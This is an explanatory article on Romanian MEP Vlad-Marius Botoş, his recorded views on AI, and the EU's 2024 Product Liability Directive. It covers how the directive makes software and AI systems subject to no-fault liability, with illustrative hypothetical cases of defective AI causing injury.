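# Vlad-Marius Botoş and the extension of EU product liability to software and AI

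## Botoş, his views on AI and his part in the law

Vlad-Marius Botoş is a Romanian politician who was a member of the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. He belongs to the Save Romania Union (USR), a liberal anti-corruption party, and sat with the centrist Renew group. His connection with artificial intelligence comes mainly through the Product Liability Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. As co-rapporteurs, Botoş and Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted Parliament's position on the bill and negotiated it with the governments of the member states.

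The Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the company was not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Firms that sell diagnostic programs or software for self-driving cars will then have roughly the same liability for defects that makers of goods such as kettles have had since the 1980s. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal on fault-based liability for AI, which leaves the directive as the main EU-wide law on compensation for injuries caused by AI.

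### Strict liability and the 1985 directive

A person who claims damages in a European court usually has to prove fault. If a heating controller overheats and burns down a kitchen, the owner must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a competent firm would have run. The manufacturer holds that kind of evidence. Under strict liability, also called no-fault liability, the owner has to prove only that the controller was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. A product counts as defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people have a right to expect. A manufacturer that tested diligently but still sold a dangerous controller has to pay, unless one of a few defences applies.

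The member states adopted this rule in 1985, in Council Directive 85/374/EEC. The argument for it is that manufacturers should carry the risks of mass production. Even a careful factory will produce a few dangerous items, and the manufacturer, unlike the person who is hurt, can insure against that and spread the cost over its prices. The Commission kept this argument in its proposal for the new law, describing strict liability as still "the sole means of adequately solving the problem" of sharing technological risk fairly (European Parliament, table of negotiating texts, 2023).

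Software fitted badly into this scheme. The 1985 directive defines a product as any movable thing and explicitly includes electricity. A program inside a washing machine raised less difficulty, because the machine is a movable thing and its manufacturer is liable for the whole of it. But a program that someone downloads or uses on a remote server is not obviously a thing, so a person harmed by one could lose in court before the judge considered whether it was defective.

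The European Parliament's 2023 committee report, A9-0291/2023, reprints the Commission's account of the problem beside the committees' changes to it. According to the Commission, new technologies, including AI, had created "legal uncertainty", above all about the meaning of "product", and growing technical complexity had made it harder for injured people to gather evidence. The Commission addressed the uncertainty by stating explicitly that software is a product. The committees kept the Commission's account but added that the 1985 directive had been effective and that the revision should avoid disproportionate costs for small firms and start-ups.

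### A member from Romania

Botoş studied at the Vasile Goldiş Western University of Arad, in the west of Romania. Before joining USR in 2016, he belonged to the Christian Democratic National Peasants' Party, Civic Force and the National Liberal Party. He was speaking in the European Parliament by 16 September 2019, the date of the first speech in *169 Plenary speeches of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ* on Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's records. Some biographical pages wrongly date his arrival there to November 2020.

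The titles in that list give a fair idea of his interests. He spoke again and again about regional funds, border regions, Moldova, and Romania's long wait to join the Schengen area. Consumer law was another steady subject: the common phone charger, toy safety, the right to repair, consumer credit, and the General Product Safety Regulation, which governs what may be sold in the first place. Only two of the 169 titles mention AI. One is a debate of May 2021 on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers, the other the debate of June 2023 on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. (Dragoş Tudorache, another Romanian member of Renew, was co-rapporteur on the AI Act. Botoş was not.)

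### How the bill became law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind, and both Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree on the text. The Commission adopted its proposal on 28 September 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In Parliament, the Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee and the Legal Affairs committee handled the bill jointly. Botoş and Arimont were appointed co-rapporteurs on 31 January 2023, Botoş for the internal market committee and Arimont for legal affairs. By the time of the committee vote, Botoş was a full member rather than a substitute, according to the European Parliament's attendance list.

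The committees debated the bill three times between March and June 2023. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* counts 387 amendments from members, dated 4 May. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 14 June. On 9 October the committees adopted their report by 33 votes to 2, with support from groups ranging from The Left to the far-right Identity and Democracy. Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* notes that seven compromise amendments passed with it.

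Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, and the independent Miroslav Radačovský voted against. Jurzyca and his Polish colleague Kosma Złotowski attached a minority opinion. They argued that the old directive had worked well on the whole, that the Commission had not shown how large the problem was, and that nobody had estimated the net effect on consumers, who might end up paying through higher prices. The last complaint has some force, since the committees themselves asked the Commission to report, some years after the law takes effect, on its costs to business and its net benefit to consumers.

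Parliament and Council negotiators met on 23 October 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 14 December. The two committees approved it by 40 votes to 2 on 22 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The full Parliament followed on 12 March, with 543 votes in favour, 6 against and 58 abstentions. Parliament approved a corrected version on 17 September, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Council gave its final approval in October, after Botoş had left Parliament. The final *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024) repeals the 1985 directive instead of amending it.

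### What a co-rapporteur can decide

A rapporteur writes the first draft of Parliament's amendments, hears from companies, consumer groups and governments, and looks for wording that a majority will accept. The rapporteur also speaks for Parliament in the talks with the Council. This gives a rapporteur real influence, because most members never study a bill closely and the first draft shapes the debate. But a rapporteur has only one vote in committee and one in plenary, and has to negotiate from the position Parliament has adopted. Botoş shared the post with a member of another political group, and the two negotiated the text with nine "shadow rapporteurs", whom the groups had appointed to follow the bill.

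The committee report includes a voluntary list of those who gave input on the draft. The list includes Google, Meta, Amazon, the appliance maker Miele, several insurers, the European consumer organisation BEUC, and the permanent representations of France, Germany and Belgium. It also includes the Arad office of Romania's consumer protection authority. Botoş took his degree in Arad.

Lost data is the clearest example of the outcome differing from what the co-rapporteurs wanted. In the explanatory statement at the end of the report, which both men signed, Botoş and Arimont wrote that existing privacy laws already dealt adequately with the loss or corruption of data, and that they did "not see a need" to include it in the new directive. The committees included it anyway, for private data and for losses above 1,000 euros. The law as adopted also covers it, but has no such threshold. The statement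 presumably dates from the first draft, since it contradicts the amendments in the same report. The co-rapporteurs also wanted courts to presume a defect only where one was "highly likely", but the committees settled for "possible".

So neither the committee report nor the directive shows what Botoş personally thought. Even the explanatory statement is a joint text, and no one outside the negotiation can tell which sentences were his. It does make clear that the two men wanted a "fair allocation of risk", opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof, and worried that too heavy a regime would mean fewer innovative products and higher prices in Europe.

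Members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether the rules should cover all software. In the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats take credit for defeating a "right-wing block" that resisted this. The group argues that victims of a faulty computer program should be able to receive compensation, as victims of a faulty smart fire alarm would. This is the group's account of its own victory, and the term "right-wing block" does not settle where Botoş stood, since his group, Renew, sits in the centre of the chamber. The account does suggest that the coverage of standalone software, which matters a great deal for AI, was not certain in the committees.

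### What Botoş has said about AI

The record of Botoş's own views consists only of two batches of amendments to non-binding resolutions, a three-paragraph speech on the AI Act, and three quotations in press releases about product liability. The amendments need careful reading because Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, so readers have to tell them apart from the meaning. It also does not show whether other members signed the amendments.

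The earliest batch of amendments, listed in Parltrack's *38 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2017(INI)*, dates from October 2020 and concerns AI in education, culture and broadcasting. Its subjects range from digital skills and teacher training to cultural heritage, the creative industries and the algorithms that recommend films and videos. A few amendments address harm. One warns that biased input data can lead to discriminatory results, and another calls for legally binding ethical conditions on AI in schools, with children's data in mind. A third concerns deepfakes, which the draft resolution had apparently called an imminent threat to democracy. It keeps that warning and adds that AI is also an "invaluable tool" for finding and labelling fakes. The batch also describes AI as "a tool for people and common good", an idea Botoş returned to three years later.

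Product liability first comes up in January 2021, when the internal market committee was preparing a resolution on the digital single market and AI. The draft seems to have called on the Commission to update "the existing liability framework" to meet the challenges of technologies such as AI. The amendment under Botoş's name in Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2216(INI)* changes this to the existing product liability and product safety framework. The draft therefore already called for reform, and Botoş specified which laws to update. Two years later, he became co-rapporteur for the revision of the product liability law.

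In another amendment from the same day, Botoş removed the draft's call for a broad functional definition of AI, which would have covered all automated decision-making, complex algorithmic systems and machine learning. He argued instead that "a concrete definition of AI is not necessary", so that rules can adapt to later developments, and noted that cybersecurity and even the internet have no common definition either. This argument is weaker for a law like the AI Act, which imposes special duties on AI systems and so has to specify which systems it covers. It is stronger for product liability, because a law that covers all software also covers AI. The Product Liability Directive contains no definition of AI, but nothing connects this with his amendment, and the Commission's 2022 proposal already had none.

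The remaining amendments of early 2021 lean towards lighter and more uniform regulation, on condition that consumers are protected. One replaces a call for more support for the digital economy with a call for an "innovation-friendly regulatory environment". Another apparently removes a proposal for specialised national boards to weigh the benefits and harms of high-risk AI projects, and adds a request that member states recognise one another's decisions. Botoş was more cautious than the draft about regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The draft had offered them to start-ups regardless of the product's risk, whereas his amendment would take into account both the risk and the possible gain in welfare.

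In February 2021 he cited the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, for the claim that Europe does well in academic AI research but lags in funding and commercial use. He attributed part of the gap to public distrust and a poor understanding of both risks and benefits. He proposed that governments fund public awareness of the technology.

His speech in the AI Act debate on 13 June 2023, given in Romanian, follows the same lines. In the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), he describes AI as an instrument that can benefit many sectors and that, like any tool, should serve people's well-being. He wanted rules for fields with major risks to human rights and safety, but objected to drastic conditions and needless limits where the risk did not call for them. He argued for balance, saying that other countries were also developing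 AI and Europe was already behind them. He closed by saying that education had to adapt across the whole Union so that nobody was left behind. He did not mention liability, although he had been co-rapporteur on the liability bill for more than four months.

Botoş also did not mention catastrophic risk, though several other speakers did that afternoon. Alexandra Geese, a German Green who spoke directly after him, cited a survey in which, she said, half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Barry Andrews, of Botoş's own group, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on an existential threat to humanity. Botoş was closer to Dita Charanzová, also of Renew, who compared AI to a hammer, saying that people can hit their fingers with one but nobody bans hammers. His amendments and press statements do not discuss extinction, loss of human control over AI,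 or large-scale disasters. The phrase "AI safety" appears once, in an amendment of February 2021, as an example of a new field in which more people should seek careers.

His three press statements on the liability bill are even shorter. After the committee vote in October 2023, he welcomed a balance between citizens' interests and legal clarity for business "regarding software and the loss and corruption of data", according to a statement from Parliament's press office reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*. He was praising a protection of data that he and Arimont had earlier thought unnecessary. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been defending the compromise, as rapporteurs are expected to do. He also pointed out that consumer protection agencies could help people build their case. Arimont did not mention this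 in his statement.

In December, after the agreement with the Council, he called the revision "long awaited". The European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products* quotes him as saying that all Europeans should have the same right to compensation when new products cause damage, but that lawmakers had to proceed carefully to encourage innovation. Parltrack lists a plenary speech by him on the bill on 11 March 2024, the day before the final vote, but gives only its date and title. The next day's press statement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces, listed three aims: relief for victims, clarity for companies, and a European approach to "new products and technologies".

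Arimont said much the same as Botoş in the same three releases. He too spoke each time of a balance between victims and legal certainty, and Agence Europe remarked in October 2023 that the two men's words echoed each other. But Arimont spoke more directly about AI. In March 2024 he said that the directive "ensures that defective software, apps and AI lead to liability" and that it also protected digital start-ups. Botoş did not use the words "artificial intelligence" in any of his three statements; he came nearest in October 2023, when he mentioned software. The decision to bring AI within the law was made before either man was appointed. The Commission's text of September 2022 already listed AI systems among the kinds of software that count as products and treated the companies that provide them as manufacturers.

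## Which software and AI systems the law covers

The Product Liability Directive covers nearly all software that businesses supply in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. The main exception is open-source software that people develop and share outside any business. The law applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

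### What counts as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. It does not define software, but one of its recitals, the numbered introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. Software is a product however it reaches the user. A translation program is covered whether it runs on a customer's laptop or on the provider's server for a monthly fee.

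The directive does not treat information as a product, so it leaves out the content of e-books and media files, as well as "the mere source code of software", the instructions as programmers write them. A mistake in published source code creates no liability by itself, but a company that turns the code into a working app and sells it is liable for the app. Digital manufacturing files count as products because they control machines directly. If a faulty design file makes a 3D printer produce a bicycle part that snaps, the company that sold the file is liable.

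Services are also outside the directive, with an exception for some digital services. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the service is within the manufacturer's control. The directive's examples include live traffic data in a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Internet access does not count, since manufacturers cannot control it, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may still be defective.

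The Commission's 2022 proposal already contained most of this. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023) shows that the committees added a reference to software-as-a-service, which the provider runs and customers use over the internet. The final directive kept that reference but dropped several sentences that would have helped developers.

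The most important of these concerned the producer's "original intent" for software that normally poses little risk but ends up in a product people expect to be safer, such as a life-sustaining medical device. For example, a developer might sell a timer module for ovens, and a medical company might build it into an infusion pump. A drift of a few seconds an hour would not matter in an oven, but in a pump it could give a patient the wrong dose. Under the committees' wording, a court deciding whether the timer was defective would have had to consider that the developer never meant it for a pump.

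The developer probably lost less than this suggests, because the sentence was only in the recitals and two rules in the final articles have a similar effect. First, courts judge safety partly by a product's reasonably foreseeable use. Second, the maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

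The committees also wanted the directive to state that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it. The final directive leaves that question to other laws.

### Who is liable as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is any person or company that develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name or trademark on it. A company that builds software only for its own use also counts. Under the recitals, the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, is a manufacturer. If a chain of clinics sells a diagnostic app under its own logo, patients can sue the chain as the manufacturer, even if another firm wrote the code.

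The committees wanted to make clear that individual employees are not manufacturers if they work on a product without controlling its release. The final directive omits this clarification. A programmer could still defend against a claim by proving that the employer, not the programmer, placed the product on the market.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. For some products, safety law determines which modifications are substantial. For the rest, the directive treats a change as substantial if it both affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

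A firm that retrains a general chatbot to recommend drug doses, without the developer's consent, would probably meet both conditions, while a firm that only translates the menus would not. The first firm could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. This may be hard for a neural network, because retraining can alter behaviour throughout the model. The committees' recital referred to "deployers" (organisations that use an AI system) who modify software, but the final rule applies to anyone who does so.

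A manufacturer outside the EU is also liable, but suing it may be slow or pointless, so the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores, packs or dispatches the goods is liable. A shop is liable only if it fails to name its own supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think the marketplace itself was supplying the product.

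These rules suit physical goods better than AI services. A chatbot that people use directly from a server on another continent doesn't pass through a warehouse and may have no importer. Unless the provider has a representative in the EU, an injured user may have to bring a claim against the provider abroad.

### What damage counts and who can claim

Only people can claim, not companies. They don't need to have bought the product, so a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can claim from its manufacturer. Heirs can take over a claim, as can an insurer that has already paid the victim. Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group where the law allows it.

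All three versions of the text cover death, physical injury and damage to property other than the defective product itself. They differ on the points below.

| Type of damage | Commission proposal (2022) | Committee report (2023) | Final directive (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Medically recognised harm | Serious harm that needs treatment, certified by a court-ordered expert | Medically recognised and certified harm that affects general health and could require treatment |
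| Property used only for work | Not covered | Not covered, but member states encouraged to cover it for very small firms | Not covered |
| Lost or corrupted data | Covered unless used exclusively for work | Covered if not used for work, if the damage is irreversible and the loss exceeds 1,000 euros | Covered if not used for work, with no minimum loss |
| Pain and suffering | Left to national law | Left to national law | Covered where national law allows compensation |

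The final directive covers damage to property used partly for work, but not the loss of data used partly for work. Suppose a teacher keeps family photos and lesson plans on one laptop, and a defective program from another company makes it overheat and burn out. The teacher can claim for the laptop, because it was partly for private use, and for the photos, but not for the lesson plans. The teacher also could not claim for an address book that lists both friends and colleagues, or for photos that can be downloaded again at no cost. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

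### Free and open-source software

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open-source software. Volunteers write much of it, and they could hardly insure themselves against injuries caused by products they don't know about. The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing code to a project or posting it on a public repository does not by itself make someone liable, and supply by non-profit organisations is normally exempt.

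The exemption ends when the supplier charges for the software. It also ends when the supplier asks for personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer therefore loses the exemption by collecting email addresses for advertising, but not by collecting crash reports solely to fix security holes.

Suppose a volunteer writes a library, a reusable piece of code, that estimates distances from camera images, and posts it online for free. A German company builds it into a robot lawnmower and sells the mower. The library miscalculates a distance, and the mower injures a neighbour's foot and destroys a phone. The neighbour can claim medical costs, lost wages and the value of the phone from the company, even though it did not write the faulty code. The volunteer is not liable, having never placed a product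 on the market. The company also cannot recover the money from the volunteer under the directive, which provides for recourse only against others who are liable.

The answer in the committees' recital 13a was the same. The recital's wording is very close to that of an amendment that Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists under the German Social Democrat René Repasi.

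If the developer had charged for the library, the neighbour could claim the full amount from either the developer or the lawnmower company. The committees would have exempted a small software firm in that position from liability, as long as another company was liable. Under the final directive, the lawnmower company may agree by contract not to recover the money from the small firm, but the neighbour can still sue the firm.

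It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that publishes an AI model. Suppose a large company lets anyone download a language model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without asking for money or personal data. The company would have had a good case under the committees' version, which exempted open-source software unless the supplier asked for one or the other. The final version also requires that the supply be outside a commercial activity, and under the directive's definitions, commercial supply can be free of charge. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services looks commercial in the ordinary sense. It could argue, however, that the recital on open source mentions only payment and personal data as signs of commercial supply.

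The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, gives some guidance by analogy. Under a recital quoted in GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024), open-source products are not commercial if their manufacturers do not monetise them. The Commission has since explained that commercial activity includes selling paid enterprise editions and monetising services through the software, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. On that reading, a free model that brings in paying customers could well be commercial. But courts do not have to interpret the Product Liability Directive the same way.

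Such a model may not count as open source under the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act relieves open models of some duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture, according to the text quoted by Interoperable Europe, a Commission website. The directive, however, refers only to openly shared source code and the freedom to use, modify and redistribute the software, so a company that publishes weights but keeps its code secret, or forbids certain uses, may not qualify. Either way, a manufacturer that builds the model into a paid product is liable for it, just as the lawnmower company is for the library.

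### The dispute over standalone software

Some members of the European Parliament wanted to exempt standalone software, which people use by itself and not as part of another product. Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists several such amendments. One would have limited the definition of a product to embedded software, and another would have exempted both standalone software and "new innovative software". Złotowski also proposed a five-year exemption for software from very small firms, and a rule that bugs of a type the public should expect do not make a product defective. Eugen Jurzyca's name is also on the innovative software amendment, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)*.

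BSA, which represents business software companies, made a similar case, arguing that modern software often resembles a service and that customers can use it in almost unlimited ways that its developer cannot control. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, adds that standalone software "cannot physically act upon any person or property" and that developers can quickly fix bugs with remote updates.

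The point about physical harm is weak, because a program that calculates the wrong insulin dose can kill someone without touching them, and an update the next day comes too late. The point about control is stronger, but the directive partly addresses it by excusing component makers when the larger product's design caused the defect.

The industry also objected to the cost. The trade association CCIA Europe (2023) denied that the law merely clarified existing rules, and warned of higher insurance costs. Project DISCO's *Product Liability Directive*, a blog post from the final negotiations, put the average rise in liability premiums at 25 per cent, but does not show how it reached that figure, and premiums are only part of a company's costs. The post no longer asked for standalone software to be exempt, but proposed that liability depend on how "essential" the software was to the product around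 it. The committees had put that idea in a recital, but the final directive omits it. DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, still had reservations about standalone software on the day of the committee vote.

The S&D Group opposed an exemption for standalone software, which it compared with the smart fire alarm. Repasi proposed amendments to make the law cover software of any kind, however it is supplied, and the committees adopted that principle. They did not adopt all of his group's demands; he had also wanted compensation for stolen data and purely financial loss.

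After the vote, Botoş said the compromise included the elements important to the various political groups. It did not include the exemption for standalone software.

### Chatbots and social media

Even with the broad definition of software, it is unclear whether every online service is a product. In the United States, thousands of people have sued social media and chatbot companies over addiction, depression and suicide. The European Law Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Vienna, expects similar cases in Europe. Its *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) examines whether the directive would apply to them, but presents its answers as tentative because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Several of its authors also worked on the institute's earlier proposals for the reform, so they know the law well but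 are not detached from it.

The institute distinguishes between a company that supplies software for others to use and one that uses software to provide a service. It compares this to the difference between buying a car and taking a taxi. To decide who is using a program, the institute looks at who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts or data, and who checks the output. A chatbot's customer usually does all four, so the chatbot is a product. If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely person to attempt suicide, its provider could be liable as a manufacturer.

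The same program can be a product for one company and part of a service for another. When a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer and the system misses a tumour, the developer has supplied a product, but the hospital has provided a medical service. A skin cancer app that a patient uses at home is a product, with no medical service involved.

Social media is harder to classify, because the platform selects and orders the posts. The institute accepts that this may be a service, but suggests that the platform could still be liable as the manufacturer of the software it built to do so. The institute relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which the Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a public hospital made for use in another hospital under the same authority. The comparison is uncertain, because a fluid is easier to separate from an operation than a recommendation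 algorithm is from a social network. Another possibility is to treat the phone app as the product and the platform behind it as a connected service, though the institute itself wonders whether that is too far-fetched.

Platforms would not be liable merely for displaying other people's mistakes. In one of the institute's examples, a user posts a home remedy for a skin disease but types eight hours instead of eight minutes, and a reader who follows it has a skin reaction. The platform has only passed on information, as a newspaper would. But if the platform's AI system generates the remedy itself, the platform may be liable because the error comes from the software. The institute reaches the same conclusion if the system has wrongly learned to show only the remedies with the longest treatment times.

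Even if a chatbot or platform counts as a product, the user can claim compensation only for the types of damage that the directive covers. Depression can qualify if a doctor certifies it and it affects the person's general health, but anxiety or low mood that falls short of a medically recognised condition does not.

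## How long a manufacturer answers for software and AI

Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product's safety by what people could expect on the day it went on sale, and a manufacturer escaped liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. This works for a ladder, because the manufacturer has no influence over it after the sale and is hardly to blame if a customer damages it. But software companies keep changing their products after selling them. A company can send a faulty update to a million machines overnight, and under the old rule it could argue that every one of them had been safe when sold.

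The Product Liability Directive keeps the old rule for products that have left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that still controls a product can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale.

### What counts as control

Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a manufacturer has control over a component, connected service or update if it supplies the item or agrees to someone else supplying it. It also has control over a product for as long as it can send updates, even if it sends none.

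In the European Parliament's committee report, a product stayed within the manufacturer's control only in so far as the manufacturer decided to supply updates or let others do so. The broader test, under which the ability to send updates was enough, came from the national governments, as the Parliament's table of the negotiating texts shows.

A manufacturer can also be liable for other companies' software. If it advertises a smart television as including a video app, it is liable for defects in the app, even if customers must download it from another company's website. Merely recommending a brand or making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. The Commission's proposal was stricter, treating a recommendation as a sign of control.

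### Systems that keep learning

Some AI systems change after the sale without any update because they learn from the data they collect in use. A court deciding whether such a product is defective has to consider the effect of this learning and when the product left the manufacturer's control, which for a connected device may be years after the sale.

According to one recital, people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software and algorithms that prevent dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" therefore remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. If a cleaning robot learns to cross a hallway faster by pushing obstacles aside, and then pushes a toddler down the stairs, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned to do this in the customer's home. The sentence about unexpected behaviour is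 in neither the Commission's proposal nor the committee report, so it must have come from the governments or the final negotiations.

### Faulty and missing updates

If a manufacturer controls an update that introduces a defect, it cannot defend itself by proving that the product was safe when sold. The same applies to a defect in a connected service.

The manufacturer also loses this defence if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, a security flaw might let strangers switch on a smart oven remotely. If the manufacturer could send a fix but does not, and a hacker uses the flaw to start a fire, the manufacturer has to pay for the kitchen. The hacker's part in the fire does not reduce the amount. If the manufacturer did send a fix and the owner negligently ignored it, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. The committees wanted to take account of whether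 the owner had the technical skill to install an update. The final directive does not mention skill, but a court could still consider it when deciding whether the owner was negligent.

Other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life, but the directive does not require anyone to provide updates. Some companies may therefore be tempted to give up the ability to send updates, for example by closing their servers, and then argue that later defects are outside their control. This is risky because a connected oven that nobody can patch may be less safe than people are entitled to expect, which would make it defective from the start.

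The committees proposed making manufacturers liable for faulty and missing updates only during the product's "reasonably expected lifespan". The final directive has no such limit. A manufacturer that can still update a seven-year-old oven cannot escape liability just because most ovens of that type last five years. But a court considers the expected lifespan, among other things, when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, so the oven's age may still help the manufacturer.

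Improving a product does not by itself make the earlier version defective. Without this rule, every safety update would look like an admission of liability, and companies would have a reason to hold updates back.

### Substantial modification

The law treats a product as new after a substantial modification, broadly an unforeseen change in what it does that also makes it more dangerous. An original manufacturer that makes or consents to such a change cannot argue that the product was safe beforehand. If an outsider makes the change and becomes liable as the new manufacturer, the original manufacturer is still liable for defects that were there from the start. Ordinary repairs do not make the repairer liable.

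The committees added that the directive should not discourage outsiders from updating products that the manufacturer has stopped supporting, since such updates keep products in use longer. The final directive leaves this out.

An AI system can also modify itself substantially through continuous learning. According to the recitals, the modified system then counts as a new product from the time the change happens. That date may be hard to establish, because gradual learning, unlike an update, has no release date, and the system may become a different product without anyone noticing. Companies that sell such systems will probably have to record how the systems' behaviour changes.

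### An example with dates, and the time limits

Suppose a manufacturer puts a home robot on the market on 1 March 2027. Its arm stops as soon as it touches a person. On 1 March 2029 the manufacturer sends an update that makes the arm faster, but a programming error in the update makes the arm stop too late. On 20 April the arm breaks the owner's wrist. On 1 June an engineer tells her that the update caused the injury.

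Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could have argued that the robot was safe in 2027. That argument doesn't help under the new directive, because the manufacturer supplied the update. The owner has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, so her deadline is 1 June 2032.

An injured person must also sue within ten years of the day the product reached the market. If the same fault injures a guest in May 2038, the guest is too late, because the ten years ended on 1 March 2037. If the 2029 update had been a substantial modification, the ten years would run until 1 March 2039 and the guest could still sue. The update would have been substantial if, for example, it had also enabled the robot to lift people out of bed, a use the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment.

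The committees' wording was confusing. Under one sentence, the ten years ran from the last update that caused the damage, which would have given the guest until 2039. Under another, an update that fell short of a substantial modification did not restart the period. The final directive keeps only the second rule.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *New Product Liability Directive* (2023), the three-year and ten-year limits already existed under the 1985 directive. The new directive adds a longer limit for injuries that are slow to emerge. The Commission proposed 15 years, the Council of the European Union 20 and the committees 30, and the final limit is 25. Botoş and Arimont did not discuss updates or time limits in their explanatory statement, so there is no basis for attributing the 30-year proposal to either of them personally.

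The longer limit could help a patient who develops cancer 18 years after faulty planning software set their radiation dose too high. It would not help someone first injured by a long-hidden bug in the twelfth year, because it applies only when the injury itself is slow to appear.

### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer that had control over the product can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the relevant time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. If a university laboratory had published a method that would have exposed the defect, the defence will normally fail, even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

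Under the 1985 directive, the defence for undiscoverable defects depended on the state of knowledge at the time of sale. The new directive refers to the time of sale "or" the period in which the manufacturer had control. The recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which implies that a manufacturer has to keep up with research for as long as it can send updates. A manufacturer might argue instead that it can choose between the two, and so is never liable for a defect nobody could have discovered when the product was sold, but the recital's reading fits the rest of the directive better. The committees had also included the time of the last update, but the final text does not.

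The Commission's proposal allowed only manufacturers to use the defence. The committees extended it to importers and other liable companies, and the final directive does the same.

Governments also disagreed about whether they should be able to exclude the defence, which makes manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. The three versions of the text, and the Council's position, differ as follows:

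| Text | Can a member state exclude the defence? |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal (2022) | No; the proposal drops the option that the 1985 directive gave |
| Committee report (2023) | No; the committees did not restore the option |
| Council position (2023) | Yes; the governments put the option back |
| Final directive (2024) | Yes, with conditions for new exclusions |

A country that already excludes the defence may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest such as health or security, and go no further than necessary. The government must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A country could perhaps exclude the defence for AI in medical devices, but not for all products at once.

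### Unpredictable AI and the defence

It is unclear how the defence applies when a manufacturer knew that its AI system could behave unpredictably but could not foresee the particular failure. Suppose an app uses a neural network to recommend insulin doses. The company knows that such networks sometimes give absurd answers to unusual data, and it tests the app on millions of cases. Then a rare combination of readings from two sensors makes the app recommend five times the right dose, and a patient falls into a coma.

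The company would argue that the defect is this particular error, and that no known method would have found it because nobody could have tested every combination of readings. The wording of the defence supports the company, since the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered "the defectiveness" that caused the damage. The Irish Times letter *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026) states that nobody can guarantee that AI systems are correct or fully test them in advance.

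The patient would describe the defect more broadly, as the lack of anything in the app to stop it from recommending a lethal dose. The company knew about that danger and could have set a maximum dose. The patient could cite the recital on unexpected behaviour, and could also argue that, because full testing is impossible, the company sold the app knowing that it had not found every error.

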